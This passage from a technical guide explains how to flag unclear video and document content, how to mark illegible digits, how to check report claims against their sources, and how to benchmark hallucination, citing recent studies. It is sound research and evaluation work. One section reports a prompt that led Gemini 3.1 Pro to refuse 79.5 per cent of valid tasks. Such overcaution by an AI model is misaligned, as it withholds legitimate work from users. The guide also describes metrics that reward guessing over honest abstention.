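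Agreement between different models may be a better guide to whether an answer is right than one model's confidence. Ren and Chandra (2026), in *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models*, ranked answers by how likely they were to be wrong. Comparing answers from three model families improved a standard measure of the ranking by 14 and 18 per cent on two tests. Comparing the same model's answers across four different samplings of frames improved it by less than 2 per cent. The method needs labeled videos from the footage in question, and it doesn't guarantee an error rate. The researchers also found cases where several families confidently chose the same wrong answer because it matched general knowledge, even though the video showed the opposite.

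The labeled questions should include some that the footage can't answer. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) collected realistic ones by asking 50 people to write questions about first-person clips. Two annotators then tried to answer each question from the clip. If neither could, the correct response was to abstain. A third person resolved conflicting answers. An operator could do the same with questions that managers have asked about past footage.

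### Wording a useful flag

When an agent abstains, "the footage is inconclusive" gives the reader nothing to act on. A useful flag says what is unclear, why, when, and what would settle it. For the stockroom, the flags might read:

| Reason | Flag |
|---|---|
| Blocked view | Whether the right hand touched the box is unclear. The person's body blocks the view of the hand from 04:10 to 04:13. A view from the other side of the shelf would settle it. |
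| Too small or blurred | The printing on the box is unreadable at 04:05 because the box is too small in the picture. A higher-resolution copy of the recording might settle it. |
| Outside the recording | The clip ends at 10:00 and does not show whether anyone returned the box later. Later footage or a stock count would settle it. |
| Too few frames | Whether anyone briefly touched the shelf between 02:00 and 03:00 is unclear. The agent received one frame every 4.7 seconds. Loading that minute at a higher rate might settle it. |
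| Not a visual question | The clip cannot show whether the person had permission to take the box. The stockroom's records or the supervisor might settle it. |

An agent that can load more frames should do so before it flags that it has too few. It should name a second camera only if it knows that one exists, because a reader may spend time looking for it. The agent can also invent the reason and times it gives in a flag, as it can any other claim about the video. Software can check the times against the log of frames, and a person can look at 04:10 to confirm that the body blocks the hand.

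Each flag belongs beside the statement it limits, because a reader may skip a general warning at the top of the report.

When a video does not show enough to answer but visible clues narrow the possibilities, the agent can say so and include a guess. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to respond to such guessable questions in the form "Probably X, because C", where C is the visible clue. With the three-way prompt, the share of guessable questions that the model answered with a correct guess, marked as a guess, rose from 1.6 to 40.4 per cent, and it did not abstain more often on answerable questions. When the researchers instead trained it to say that such answers "cannot be determined", it abstained on 92 per cent of the guessable questions and 16 per cent of the answerable ones.

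In the stockroom report, the guess would go in the section for inferences:

> The person in the red jacket probably removed the box, because it was on the shelf before they blocked the view and gone afterwards. The clip does not show the removal. A view of the far side of the shelf between 04:05 and 04:20 would show whether they removed it.

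## Marking unclear text in documents

A bad transcription is harder to catch than a bad description of a video. A reader who doubts a description of the stockroom clip can go to 04:10 and see the person's back. But if an agent copies the smudged quantity on the delivery note as 120 when it could read only the 1 and the 0, nothing in the transcription shows that it invented the 2.

Models readily fill in illegible characters because their guesses are usually right when the text is words. Anyone can fill in the missing letter in "deli?ery note", and so can a model trained on text. But a missing digit has ten possible values, and the digits around it rarely favor one.

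### How editors mark damaged text

Scholars who publish inscriptions and papyri also have to mark unclear text. At a meeting in Leiden in 1931, they agreed on marks that separate what an editor read from what the editor restored. The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI) standard for digital editions makes similar distinctions with tags that software can search.

| State of the text | Leiden mark | TEI tag |
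|---|---|---|
| The letter is damaged and would be ambiguous out of context | A dot under the letter | `unclear` |
| Letters are there, but the editor can't read them | One dot per letter | `gap`, with the reason "illegible" |
| Letters are missing | [...], one dot per letter | `gap`, with the reason "lost" |
| The editor has restored missing letters | [abc] | `supplied` |
| The editor has expanded an abbreviation | a(bc) | `ex` |

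An editor puts a dot under a damaged letter even if the rest of the word makes clear which letter it is, because the dot describes the letter's condition, not the editor's confidence in the word. In TEI, an editor who supplies text can record whether it is based on evidence from inside the document, evidence from outside it, or conjecture.

The Leiden marks don't suit numbers on a modern form. If the middle digit of a three-digit quantity is illegible, replacing it with a dot would turn the quantity into "1.0", for example. Restoring the digit as "1[2]0" is no safer, because a program that strips punctuation will turn that into 120. An agent should use an unmistakable mark, such as a question mark, and keep any restoration in a separate field.

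### Three grades of legibility

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KIE-HVQA, a test of whether vision-language models make these distinctions. Its 400 items are based on receipts, identity cards and similar documents, with blur or other damage added to the answers. To label part of the test, the researchers cut out each damaged character and asked two models whether it was visible, and people settled any disagreements. Showing one character at a time prevented guesses based on the rest of the word.

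The test sorts characters into three grades. A model should copy clear characters, copy partly hidden ones that a person could still recognize but mark them as damaged, and leave unreadable ones blank. In the paper's example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly hidden e, an unreadable t and i, and six clear letters. The correct transcription is "Beau", two blanks and "ful", although any English speaker could complete the word. An editor would print "Beau[ti]ful", using brackets to mark the restored letters. This is more useful, but KIE-HVQA has no grade for it.

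One of the paper's illustrations closely resembles the delivery note. When the second digit of the carbohydrate figure on a nutrition label was covered, Qwen2-VL-7B answered "54.1g". On another label, GPT-4o gave the sodium content as "224mg" without mentioning that the middle digit was partly hidden.

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that earn a higher reward. The reward compares the model's clear characters, unclear characters and final text with the correct ones, using

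*similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text*

where the edit distance is the number of single characters to insert, delete or replace. A further factor lowers the reward when the model miscounts the marked characters.

This reward only lightly penalizes a made-up digit in a short number. For the delivery note, the correct final text would be "1", a blank and "0". Writing "120" gets one of the three characters wrong, so that part of the reward is 0.67 even though the quantity is made up. The blank is also risky, because a program that removes spaces would turn the quantity into 10.

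The trained model averaged 58.05 on the test, about 28 points more than GPT-4o (30.21) and 23 more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the other models. The worked examples alone brought it to 52.20, and reinforcement learning added only about six more points. Its scores on three ordinary reading tests barely changed. When the researchers rewarded the model only for clear characters, it scored 44 instead of 61 on unclear ones.

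GPT-4o is now an old model, and the comparison was not quite even because GPT-4o, unlike the trained model, had no training in the marking format. The results table also appears to contain a copying error, since the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models have identical scores in every column.

### Newer models

In *RxScribe Bench* (2026), Somil, Saini and colleagues found that more recent models still fill in empty fields. They gave four models 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics and a form to complete for each. Annotators had labeled every field as clear, partial, blurred or not visible. The table combines partial and blurred fields as "hard".

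| Model | Empty fields filled in | Hard fields left blank | Score on hard fields answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 7.4% | 22.2% | 63.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.7% | 24.2% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.1% | 19.4% | 63.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.7% | 19.9% | 57.9% |

The two models that attempted the largest number of hard-to-read fields also filled in the largest number of empty fields. But a person had managed to read every hard field, so the test didn't include illegible text, such as a smudged word, where leaving a gap is correct.

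In one group of tasks in *Beyond Blind Compliance*, Zhou, Wu and Chang (2026) blurred or covered the text that a model needed. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 identified the problem and explained it correctly in 20.5 per cent of these tasks. Adding an instruction to check first whether the task was possible raised this to 69 per cent. Across the whole test, the same instruction led it to refuse 9.5 per cent of the valid tasks, up from none.

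The instruction made Gemini 3.1 Pro perform worse. Its rate on the unreadable text fell from 23 to 12.5 per cent, and it refused 79.5 per cent of the valid tasks. A milder prompt, to verify only if needed, cut those refusals to 19.5 per cent. An operator should therefore test such an instruction on both legible and damaged documents before adopting it. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with people about the explanations 83 per cent of the time.

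### Why numbers are worse than words

*Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers on DocHallu, a collection of 2,671 pairs of original and damaged documents. Every model invented content, and did so more often with numbers than with words, probably because a damaged word often has only one sensible completion.

They also looked for where the errors begin using activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. The errors were strongly associated with the vision encoder, and the part of the model that writes text could then amplify them. If the encoder's features for a smudge already resemble those for a 2, telling the model to be careful may not help much.

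*MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. It uses a test that changes one letter in two or three words per page, making them meaningless, and counts how many of these words a model copies faithfully. Training the encoder to also reconstruct the image improved the score by 2.6 per cent, so a better encoder helps a little.

Hwang and colleagues also had a language model filter the answers afterwards, which cut exposure to invented content by 36 per cent on average and by 88 per cent at best. A checker that compares a report with the transcript instead of the image would do worse on a smudged digit, because the invented digit is already in the transcript.

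### What the character error rate misses

Developers usually judge transcription by the character error rate:

*(characters replaced + deleted + inserted) ÷ characters in the correct text × 100%*

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) reports character error rates (CER) for 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, mostly typewritten and scanned from microfilm. Qwen 3.6, in its reasoning mode, had the lowest median error rate of any system, at 1.72 per cent, but its mean was 11.17 per cent because it failed badly on a few pages. DocTR, a traditional optical character recognition (OCR) program, had a higher median, at 5.74 per cent, but a slightly lower mean, at 10.23 per cent. An archive that looked only at the medians would not expect the pages with very high error rates.

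Even a page with a low error rate can contain invented text. The prompt told models not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" where they couldn't read it. On a patch with no recoverable text, most of them still wrote plausible words, which differed between models. The models also added names to lists and replaced people and countries with others, often where the print was clear.

These errors hardly affect the score. If a model adds the line "Ana Silva" to a list of 2,000 characters, the ten extra characters, counting the line break, raise the error rate by half a percentage point. In an archive that investigators use to identify victims of the dictatorship, that one error could matter more than all the others on the page. Gardella and colleagues give examples of such additions but don't count them, so how often they occur is unknown. They also tested only models that could run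 on their own computers, which excludes the leading commercial ones.

Models also correct spelling without saying so. For *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Mohta and colleagues altered words in 1,706 documents, for instance by swapping letters for similar-looking ones. On the scientific papers in the set, these swaps lowered Qwen3-VL-235B's character-level score by 3 points and its word-level score by 12. When the model got an altered word wrong, it wrote the original word 80 per cent of the time. The swaps barely lowered the scores of Tesseract, a traditional OCR program, though it was less accurate on the unaltered papers. A misspelled company name might be the only sign that a delivery note is forged, and a model that corrects the spelling would remove that sign.

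The two kinds of system fail differently, so comparing their output could show where to look again. Gardella and colleagues suggest combining the systems but didn't test this.

The character error rate can also penalize an agent for admitting that it can't read a character. Suppose a tester takes the correct text from a clean copy of the delivery note, which gives the quantity as 150. An agent that writes "1?0" makes one error, and one that writes "1[illegible]0" makes eleven. An agent that guesses "120" makes one error, and a correct guess would make none. Guessing the digit therefore never scores worse than marking it as unreadable. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive to guess in question-answering tests.

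*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) reports an audit of 1,475 recaptured pages in a benchmark. On 83 of them, human reviewers couldn't reliably verify the text against its transcription, although the clean versions were readable. To avoid rewarding guesses, testers should mark illegible characters in the reference transcription too, and report errors in names, dates and quantities separately.

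### What to report for "1?0"

Before calling the middle digit illegible, the agent should enlarge that part of the original scan, because the software may have made the digit unreadable by shrinking the page. It can also view the digit alone, as He and colleagues did for their labels, so that the 1 and 0 around it don't lead the agent to guess a quantity. A separate program could grade legibility. In an experiment in *TIQA* (2026), scores from an image-quality model generally tracked reading errors on degraded text better than the reading models' own confidence did.

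If the digit is still unreadable, the agent can report the quantity as "1?0" and say that a smudge covers the middle digit. It can add that the two legible digits leave ten possible values, from 100 to 190 in steps of ten. If part of the digit is visible, such as a curved top, the agent can describe that part and list the digits that fit. If the smudge might hide more than one digit, the agent should say so and not limit the quantity to those ten values.

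Other text on the page may support an inference. Suppose the note also lists 40 of a second product and 25 of a third, and gives a total of 185 items. The missing quantity would be

*185 − 40 − 25 = 120*

The agent can offer the subtraction result as an inference if the other numbers are legible and the total covers the same three lines in the same units. The result must also match the digits the agent can read. If the subtraction gave 137, the agent should report the conflict and leave the gap. "Most orders are for 120" is only conjecture and wouldn't justify filling the gap.

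The record would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| As written | 1?0 |
| Legibility | First and last digits clear, middle digit illegible under a smudge |
| Inferred value | Probably 120 |
| Basis | The total of 185, minus the other two lines (40 and 25) |
| Assumption | The supplier added correctly |
| What would settle it | A clean copy of the note |

The "as written" field has to accept text, because an agent can't enter "1?0" in a field that accepts only whole numbers. It also needs separate entries for "illegible" and "blank", so that readers can tell a box that was left empty from one the agent couldn't read.

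The inferred value must stay out of the first field because the supplier may have made a mistake. Suppose the smudged figure is really 150 and the supplier wrote a total of 185 instead of 215. The subtraction still gives 120, which fits "1?0". If the agent had entered 120 as the quantity, anyone checking the supplier's arithmetic would find no error, because the agent chose the digit that makes the lines add up.

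The mistake could also affect the person in the red jacket. If the report gives the delivered quantity as 120 and a stock count finds 119, exactly one appears to be missing, which seems to confirm the theft. If the report records the quantity as "1?0", nobody can tell from the count whether one is missing until someone finds a clean copy.

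## Checking each claim against its source

After the agent has written its report, software can compare every claim with the source one last time. This can catch errors that crept in late, such as a conclusion that a model added while smoothing the prose, or a citation to the wrong file. The check has four steps:

1. Split each sentence into claims that make sense alone. "They stood at the shelf and took it" becomes "The person in the red jacket stood at the shelf" and "The person in the red jacket took the box."
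2. Find the stretch of video or passage of text that the sentence cites.
3. Give the claim and that evidence to a checker, usually another model, which returns a support score.
4. Keep the claim if the score is high. If it is low, reword the claim to match the source or remove it.

A claim that fails the check can often be reworded into one that the source supports. For example, "The person takes the box at 04:13" fails, but "The person's right hand comes back into view at 04:13" is correct. The reworded claim has to be checked too, because the model that rewrites it can add another error.

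### Four scores for one report

*Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) turns these checks into scores for a whole report. The MAGMaR contest used its method, MiRAGE, to score video articles. MiRAGE is unrelated to the mirages that models produce when an image is missing. It needs a reference set of human-written claims covering what a good report would include.

Let *P* be the set of claims in the report and *R* the set in the reference, with |*P*| and |*R*| the number of claims in each. The support score *s(c, X)* estimates how well *X* supports claim *c*. The four scores are:

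- *information precision = (1 ÷ |P|) × Σ s(c, all sources)*, added up over the report's claims
- *information recall = (1 ÷ |R|) × Σ s(r, the report)*, added up over the reference's claims
- *citation precision = (1 ÷ |P|) × Σ s(c, sources cited for c)*, added up over the report's claims
- *citation recall = (1 ÷ |R|) × Σ max s(r, k)*, added up over the reference's claims, where *k* is any sentence in the report that cites a source supporting *r*

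The "max" in the last formula means each reference claim counts once, at the score of the sentence that covers it best. If no sentence with a valid citation covers it, the claim scores zero.

Suppose an agent answers the question about the box with this report:

> At 04:05 a box is on the shelf (clip). From 04:10 to 04:13 a person in a red jacket stands at the shelf and takes the box (clip). At 04:20 no box is visible on the shelf (note). The delivery note gives the quantity as "1?0" (note).

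The four sentences contain six claims. A perfect checker that answers only yes or no would give these results:

| Claim | Cited source | Does any source support it? | Does the cited source support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box is on the shelf at 04:05. | Clip | Yes | Yes |
| A person stands at the shelf from 04:10 to 04:13. | Clip | Yes | Yes |
| The person wears a red jacket. | Clip | Yes | Yes |
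| The person takes the box. | Clip | No | No |
| No box is visible on the shelf at 04:20. | Note | Yes | No |
| The note gives the quantity as "1?0". | Note | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the reference has eight claims. Four of them are in the report: the box at 04:05, the person at the shelf, the red jacket and the missing box at 04:20. The other four are that the person's back is to the camera, that their right hand is out of view, that they block the view of the shelf until 04:20, and that the far side of the shelf is out of view. The scores are then:

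- information precision: 5 ÷ 6 = 83%
- information recall: 4 ÷ 8 = 50%
- citation precision: 4 ÷ 6 = 67%
- citation recall: 3 ÷ 8 = 38%, because the report cites the note for the missing box

All four of the missing claims describe what the camera couldn't see. Without them, a reader has little reason to doubt that the person took the box. An operator who looked only at information precision would see a fairly good report with one mistake. That mistake is an accusation, but it lowers the score no more than a wrong jacket color would. Martin and colleagues offer a version of the formulas that weights claims by importance, which would help here.

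The scores also depend on the checker's cut-off. With a graded checker, MiRAGE counts a claim as supported if its rating is above 0.5, the same cut-off MARQUIS used for its records. If "The person takes the box" were rated above 0.5, information precision would be 100 per cent.

### Whole sentences and incomplete references

Two older methods for text reports, ALCE and ARGUE, check citations one sentence at a time. The second sentence of the stockroom report contains two supported claims and one unsupported claim, so the whole sentence fails. Only two of the report's four sentences pass, so it scores 50 per cent. If the agent wrote the same six claims as six short sentences, the score would rise to 67 per cent. Scoring by sentence therefore rewards choppy writing, and it doesn't identify which claim the agent should remove.

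MiRAGE can also measure precision against the reference instead of the sources, which avoids processing the video. But people who write references leave things out. The writer of the stockroom reference omitted the quantity on the delivery note because it has no bearing on where the box went. A correct reading of the note therefore counts as an error, and information precision falls to 67 per cent. Martin and colleagues accept this for information precision because they think a report should stick to the question. They call it a real limitation for citations, because whether a source supports a claim doesn't depend on whether the claim is relevant.

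### How good the checkers are

The formulas are only as reliable as the support scores that go into them. Martin and colleagues tested several checkers on claims about videos from WIKIVIDEO, where annotators had already marked what each video supported. Half the claims were supported, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Checker | Parameters | Accuracy on video claims |
|---|---|---|
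| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 7 billion | 50.5% |
| CLUE | 3 billion | 74.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 79.6% |

A score of 22.1 per cent is much worse than guessing, so something may have gone wrong in the test, such as answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* gives the same figure for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, so one of the two papers probably has the wrong label. It also reports 81.1 per cent for the 32-billion version of Qwen3-VL.

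The test was probably easier than checking a real report. Its unsupported claims came from Wikipedia sentences that none of the videos backed up. A claim a model invents after viewing a clip is likely to be closer to what the clip shows, and so harder to reject.

CLUE, the smallest checker in the table, gives the graded support scores that MARQUIS used as a filter. A claim that is plausible in general but has no support in the video should score low. To make training labels, the researchers had a larger model judge each claim five times and averaged its answers. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into 100 steps, gave each step its own token and trained CLUE to spread its probability in a narrow peak around the label. The final score is an average of the steps, weighted by their probabilities:

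*score = Σ (value of step i × probability of step i)*

CLUE's accuracy fell from 74.6 to 46.5 per cent when the researchers removed the video and left only the claim, so it does rely on the video. Its scores are still rough. On video claims, the average squared difference from people's ratings was 0.078, or a typical error of about 0.28. A claim that people rate at 0.7 could easily score anywhere from 0.4 to nearly 1, so the difference between scores of 0.6 and 0.8 means little for a single claim.

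### Does MiRAGE agree with people?

Martin and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare MiRAGE's rankings of systems with people's. On the scale used here, 100 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100 means one is the reverse of the other.

People first did the checking in place of a model. With the reference as the standard, the combined score for information precision and recall agreed fairly well with people's ratings of overall quality, at 65.7. The agreement was only 11.9 when people checked the claims against the videos themselves. People can evidently like a report that its sources don't support, so a high rating from readers is weak evidence of grounding.

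When a model checked the claims, the results depended heavily on which model it was. The table shows how well several automatic scores agreed with people's judgements of whether the videos supported the claims.

| Score | Checker | Agreement with people's grounding judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Information precision, against the videos | Qwen3.5 | 73.3 |
| Information precision, against the videos | CLUE | 20.0 |
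| Information precision, against the reference | Qwen3.5 | −6.7 |
| Citation precision, against the videos | Qwen3.5 | 26.7 |
| Citation precision, against the videos | CLUE | −6.7 |

The comparison covered only three versions of one system on ten topics, so these figures could shift a lot with more data. They still suggest checking against the sources, not a reference, to find invented content. They also make the citation scores from the MAGMaR contest, which used CLUE, less trustworthy. On the contest articles, citation precision with CLUE had an agreement of −15.9 with people's scores, though those scores were for overall quality.

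MiRAGE did better in a separate contest for reports written from text documents. Its citation precision scored 79.2 for agreement with people, compared with 66.3 for ARGUE's sentence-level score. MiRAGE's agreement fell to 71.3 with CLUE as the checker. Much of its advantage therefore came from the choice of checker, not from splitting sentences.

### Subtle errors escape strong models

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on the kind of error that good models make. Annotators labeled about 104,000 sentences from image captions as correct or incorrect. Checkers then scored how well each sentence matched its image. The table shows the checkers' AUROC for telling correct sentences from incorrect ones, as percentages, so guessing would score 50.

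| Checker | Captions by ShareGPT | Captions by GPT-5 | Captions by Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 69.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 75.8% | 54.2% |

ShareGPT, an older captioning model, made errors in 26.6 per cent of its sentences, compared with 6.5 per cent for GPT-5. As captioning models improve, they make fewer errors, but the remaining errors are harder to detect. Newer tools may do better than these two checkers, but they will also have to check captions from more recent models.

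One reason may be that false sentences often read well. When sentences were paired with an unrelated image, Llama-4 assigned a higher probability to the incorrect ones than to the correct ones. The language prior that leads a writer to invent a detail can therefore also make that detail look right to a checker.

Checkers also gave higher scores to sentences from the start of a caption, whether or not those sentences were correct, even though the checkers received each sentence alone. Saito and colleagues suggest that opening sentences tend to be generic overviews, which models favor. "A person takes a box from a shelf" is one such overview. The checkers were weakest on the number of objects and the direction they faced, so it makes sense for a person to check claims such as "two boxes are on the shelf" or "the person faces the shelf".

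### When the checker makes the writer's mistake

Models have particular trouble catching their own errors. When checking captions written by GPT-4o, GPT-4o itself scored 58.2 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 80.7 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.2 per cent on its own captions, but this is less clear evidence because every checker did badly on them.

Favoritism may explain this, but the research on it is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study in which 20 judges compared texts of equal quality. Eight favored their own text and nine favored the other. Models can also share blind spots. If two models both mistake a shadow for an empty shelf, the second will approve the first one's claim even if it doesn't favor the first one's writing.

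The evidence for blind spots is more consistent. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. On average, they favored their own answers more when those answers were wrong. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from their own model family. Models also accepted each other's errors more often when their solutions were more alike.

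Shared blind spots are therefore a stronger reason than favoritism to use a checker from a different model family. The checker also needs independent access to the evidence. Even a different model won't notice that the right hand was hidden if it receives the same 128 frames as the writer, because none of them shows those three seconds.

Using two checkers usually helps a little. When Saito and colleagues averaged the scores of Llama-4 and GPT-5-mini, the average beat the better single model by 4.5 points on ShareGPT's captions but by only 1.7 points on Gemini 3 Pro's.

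### What an imperfect checker does to a report

A checker that is right 80 per cent of the time can still remove more supported claims than unsupported ones. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported, and the checker judges 80 per cent of each kind correctly. It removes 8 of the 10 unsupported claims but also 18 of the 90 supported ones, which leaves 74 claims, 2 of them unsupported.

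The table also includes two variations. In the first, software removes a claim only if two checkers, whose errors are independent, both reject it. In the second, the original report is better.

| Report and check | Bad claims removed | Good claims removed | Bad claims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bad claims in 100, one checker | 8 | 18 | 2 of 74 (2.7%) |
| 10 bad claims in 100, two checkers must agree | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 of 90 (4%) |
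| 2 bad claims in 100, one checker | 1.6 | 19.6 | 0.4 of 79 (0.5%) |

Requiring two rejections saves most of the good claims and still removes nearly two-thirds of the bad ones. Real checkers make some of the same errors, so the benefit would be smaller. In the last row, the checker removes about 12 good claims for each bad one. As the writer becomes more accurate, automatic removal discards more good claims for each bad one it catches.

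Deleting a correct claim can also mislead readers. If the checker deletes "The person's right hand is out of view," the rest of the report looks more damning than the clip does. Flagging the 26 doubtful claims is usually safer than deleting them. A person who reviewed those 26 would find 8 of the 10 errors while checking about a quarter of the report.

### Judging answers about text documents

Text is easier for models to check than video, but the same problem appears in FACTS Grounding, Google's test of whether models keep to a document. Each task includes a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2, in which two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each fail an answer if it contains any claim the document doesn't support. A further check fails answers that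 avoid the request. Without it, a model could do well by answering "The company faced challenges in Q3" when the user asked why revenue fell. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates after this check.

In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2 per cent, ahead of GPT-5 with 69.6 and the newer Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0. By March 25, 2026, GPT-5.2 was first with 76.2 per cent, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a higher top score, 83.6 per cent, on the first version of the benchmark, but that version used different judges, so the scores aren't comparable.

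Cheng and colleagues also tested the judges on 320 answers that people had rated. The counts below follow from their published rates.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |

Both judges failed more good answers than bad ones. If they made errors at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only about 78 per cent, barely above GPT-5.2. A score of 76 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers contain invented claims.

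Failing an answer for one bad claim also makes the scores look low. If each claim has a 98 per cent chance of being grounded, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims passes only 67 per cent of the time. That standard suits a benchmark, but an operator repairing a report needs to know which claim failed.

### The right video but the wrong moment

When MiRAGE checks a citation, it gives the checker frames from the whole video, one every two seconds. A claim can therefore pass because of something that happens minutes before or after the time stated in the claim. For example, suppose a report falsely claims, "At 04:05 no box is on the shelf." A checker that gives little weight to the time could accept the claim because the shelf is empty at 04:20. This matters little for a short news clip but more for a stockroom report, which depends on the order of events.

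The software should instead send only the frames from the cited stretch, with their times. At four frames per second, the three seconds from 04:10 to 04:13 make 12 frames, compared with 300 for the whole clip at MiRAGE's rate. If those frames don't support the claim, the software can search the rest of the clip and correct the cited time if it finds support there. Some claims need frames from more than one moment, such as a claim that the box has gone, which needs frames from before and after. A claim that "no one else is visible from 04:05 to 04:20" needs frames from the whole period.

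### Qualifiers lost in splitting

Splitting can also change what a sentence means. If the report says "The person appears to be holding something, but the picture is blurred," a model might extract the claim "The person is holding something." The checker may then reject a claim that the report never made. If it accepts the claim and the software rebuilds the report from the approved claims, a cautious statement becomes a firm one. Replacing pronouns can also change the meaning, for example if "they" becomes "the man".

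MiRAGE's yes-or-no prompts reduce this risk by showing the checker the original sentence along with the claim. The splitting prompt should also tell the model to keep words such as "appears", "may" and "probably", and any reason given for them. Inferences need a separate check. For "The person may have removed the box," no frame shows the removal, so the checker should confirm the observations behind the inference and judge whether they make it reasonable.

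Statements about missing evidence are the hardest to check. MiRAGE doesn't score a sentence such as "There is no information on the location of the fire in the videos." Martin and colleagues explain that confirming an absence takes a thorough search of the sources, and that their checkers weren't trained on such claims. Software that removes every low-scoring claim could therefore delete the most careful sentences in a report. A checker can test the opposite claim instead. For "The clip does not show who took the box," it can look for any stretch in which someone takes it. If a stretch scores highly, a person should watch it. Otherwise, the sentence can stay.

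## Testing how often a system invents actions and events

A checker finds invented claims one report at a time, after the agent has written them, but an operator needs to know how often the agent invents things before relying on it. Public benchmarks show what to test, but most of their newest scores come from small open models, and their scores for commercial models are often two years old. The operator therefore has to use the benchmarks' designs to test the actual system.

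### Two questions that must both be right

VideoHallucer, from 2024, has 948 videos and uses paired questions, one about something the video shows and the other about something it doesn't. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. For the stockroom clip, a pair in this style would be "Is a box on the shelf at 04:05?" (yes) and "Is a box on the shelf at 04:20?" (no).

Pairing matters because many models tend to answer "yes". If half of a set of single questions have the answer "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 50 per cent without using the video, but it scores zero on pairs. Random guessing also scores 50 per cent on single questions, but only 25 per cent on pairs, because both answers must be right. A model that ignores the video and answers "yes" with probability *p* gets a pair right with probability *p × (1 − p)*, which never exceeds 25 per cent.

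In September 2026, Gong and colleagues published these VideoHallucer scores for open systems, three of them built as video agents or reasoners:

| System | Questions about real content | Questions about invented content | Average of the two | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6% | 68.8% | 71.7% | 49.6% |
| VideoMind-7B | 76.3% | 64.6% | 70.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.4% | 64.3% | 70.3% | 46.6% |
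| Video-R1 | 81.1% | 55.5% | 68.3% | 42.6% |
| EVA | 88.3% | 45.8% | 67.0% | 39.1% |

EVA, an agent that chooses which parts of a video to watch, was the best at confirming real content and the worst at rejecting invented content. Its average score is less than five points below Qwen2.5-VL's, but its paired score is more than ten points lower. EVA also did best of the five on two tests of ordinary video understanding, so a system that scores well on those tests still needs to be tested for invention.

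Published VideoHallucer scores aren't always comparable. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (2026) reports paired accuracy for some models, but for others only accuracy on the questions about invented content. A model could score 100 per cent on those questions by always answering "no".

### Confusable clips and rare events

Another design asks the same question about two different clips. *VIDHALLUC* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) uses clips that look different but have nearly the same representation in a common type of vision encoder, one trained to match images with captions. Many video models use this type of encoder, so they may confuse the actions in such clips. When asked "Is the prominent action in the video [action]?", the model must answer "yes" for one clip and "no" for the other. Other questions join two clips and ask about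 the order of events, such as whether cleaning the sinks came before placing a bottle of blue liquid. The benchmark has 5,002 videos and 9,295 questions.

GPT-4o, now an outdated model, answered 81 per cent of the paired yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 95 per cent for people. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, a 34-billion-parameter open model, scored 78 per cent when choosing among four actions but only 27 per cent on the yes-or-no pairs. A list of options lets a model compare the likely actions, but an agent writing a report has no such list.

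*EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) uses 400 videos and 711 questions to test whether models report what usually happens instead of what the video shows. In one video, people stand in a traffic lane while a car drives along the pedestrian crossing, and the model is asked whether the car is in the traffic lane, waiting for pedestrians on the crossing. Other items show an ordinary event and ask about a different ordinary event that did not happen. GPT-4o rejected all of these false events and answered 92 per cent of all the yes-or-no questions correctly, using only eight frames per video. The yes-or-no part was therefore already too easy in 2024 to reveal much about today's leading models.

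Newer benchmarks are designed to control what differs between the videos in a pair. *No Place to Hide* (2026), for example, uses pairs with controlled backgrounds.

### What triggers an invented action

MoHallBench is the most useful of these benchmarks for designing a new test because it varies one possible trigger at a time. Chen and colleagues released it in July 2026, with 40,493 questions about 11,306 clips that average about eight seconds. They used the shortened dives, in which models reported a water entry that had been cut from the clip, to test the effect of a familiar sequence of events.

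Familiar objects can also lead a model to invent actions, such as somebody opening a refrigerator that is only visible in the background. The researchers measured how often each action accompanied each object in a collection of household videos, then asked about likely actions that a clip didn't show. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 57 per cent of the time when the association between object and action was weak and 23 per cent when it was strongest.

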